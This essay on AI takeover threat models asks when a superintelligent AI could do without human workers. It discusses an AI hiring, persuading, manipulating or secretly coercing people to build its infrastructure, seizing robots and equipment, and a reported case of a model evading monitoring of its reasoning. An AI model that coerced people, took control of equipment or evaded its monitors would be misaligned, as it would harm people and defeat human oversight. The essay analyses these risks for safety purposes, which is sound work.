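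AI may be able to bypass most of the existing stack. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks a completely new kind of technology could take decades to develop. If Cotra is right, counting robots would give little warning.

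### AI that still needs people

Cotra points out that an AI that wiped out humanity before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. An AI that wants to survive therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive and working until robots and factories can replace them, even if AGI arrives next year and the robots and factories take another 30 years.

This argument covers only one kind of catastrophe. It does not rule out a catastrophe caused by a person who uses AI to release a pathogen, or by an AI that does not care about its own survival or misjudges what it needs. It also does not rule out an AI takeover, since Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while people still did essential physical work.

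An AI could pay people to do that work. Many people already work for companies whose owners they have never met, and an AI with money could hire contractors who each knew about only a small part of its plans. It could also persuade people that its goals were worthwhile, or threaten them. Cotra notes that an AI might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario.

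Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise expects AI to direct human workers before it runs fully autonomous robot factories, because directing people requires advances only in cognitive ability. An AI could, for example, coordinate a complicated project by following everyone's work in real time. The paper describes an economic expansion, not a takeover, but the same methods would be useful to an AI that wanted power.

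In their debate, Cotra and Lee consider an extreme version, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

How much power people would keep depends on how many of them the AI needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If AI needed only a few thousand, she thinks a small group of coerced or willing helpers would become a serious concern. Lee doubts that so few could be enough, because some jobs have to be done in particular places. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a robot can't finish the job.

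An AI that needed millions of workers would find it much harder to coerce them in secret, but it could still employ them in the ordinary way. If its companies paid well, most workers might have no reason to object until it was too late to bargain. The need for labour therefore protects better against extinction than against a gradual loss of control.

How much an AGI would rely on human workers also depends on the size of the stack it needs. If AGI could run on ten H100 chips, as Byrnes's estimates imply, it could operate for years on existing hardware and a modest supply of electricity. It would need new chips only to replace worn-out ones or to expand. An AGI that needed gigawatts of power would rely on human workers much more from the start.

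### Whether an advanced world leaves less to exploit

Self-sufficiency also depends on what the world is like when AGI arrives. Logan Zoellner argued for advancing every technology because doing so would leave the first AGI less to exploit. He imagined a world in which everyone already had AI agents to manage their money and protect them from cyberattacks, while other AIs worked at the frontiers of physics, biology and nanotechnology. In that world, an AGI would find fewer unguarded computers and have fewer powerful inventions left to make.

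Computer security provides some support for this. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes. A later AI cannot use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix for it.

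But the same model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI has sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. This work makes the world safer only if defenders fix the flaws before attackers find them. Developers also keep writing software with new flaws, and an AGI might find weaknesses that every earlier model missed.

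The main objection is that an advanced world also gives AGI more to use. Software flaws can be fixed, but chips, drones, robots and automated laboratories remain, and an AI could buy, rent or take control of them. An AGI that controls 100 million capable robots may be close to self-sufficient from the start, whereas in a world with only 10,000 it would have to wait years or rely on people.

The claim therefore seems right about weaknesses that people can repair but wrong about equipment that an AI can take over. Zoellner's proposal to advance everything would lead to more repairs but also more of that equipment. In the same discussion, he said his actual view was closer to choosing the technologies that make the world safer.

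AI systems that guard against other AIs are a harder case, because they are both a defence and something an AGI might take over. They are useful only if they are reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. If the guards were copies of the model they watched, they might also share its blind spots.

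Some defences give an AGI very little to use. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA make dangerous material harder to get, however capable AI becomes. Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, and will also try to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Faster medical research could improve defences against a pandemic, but it could also add to the knowledge and laboratory equipment available to an AGI when it arrives.
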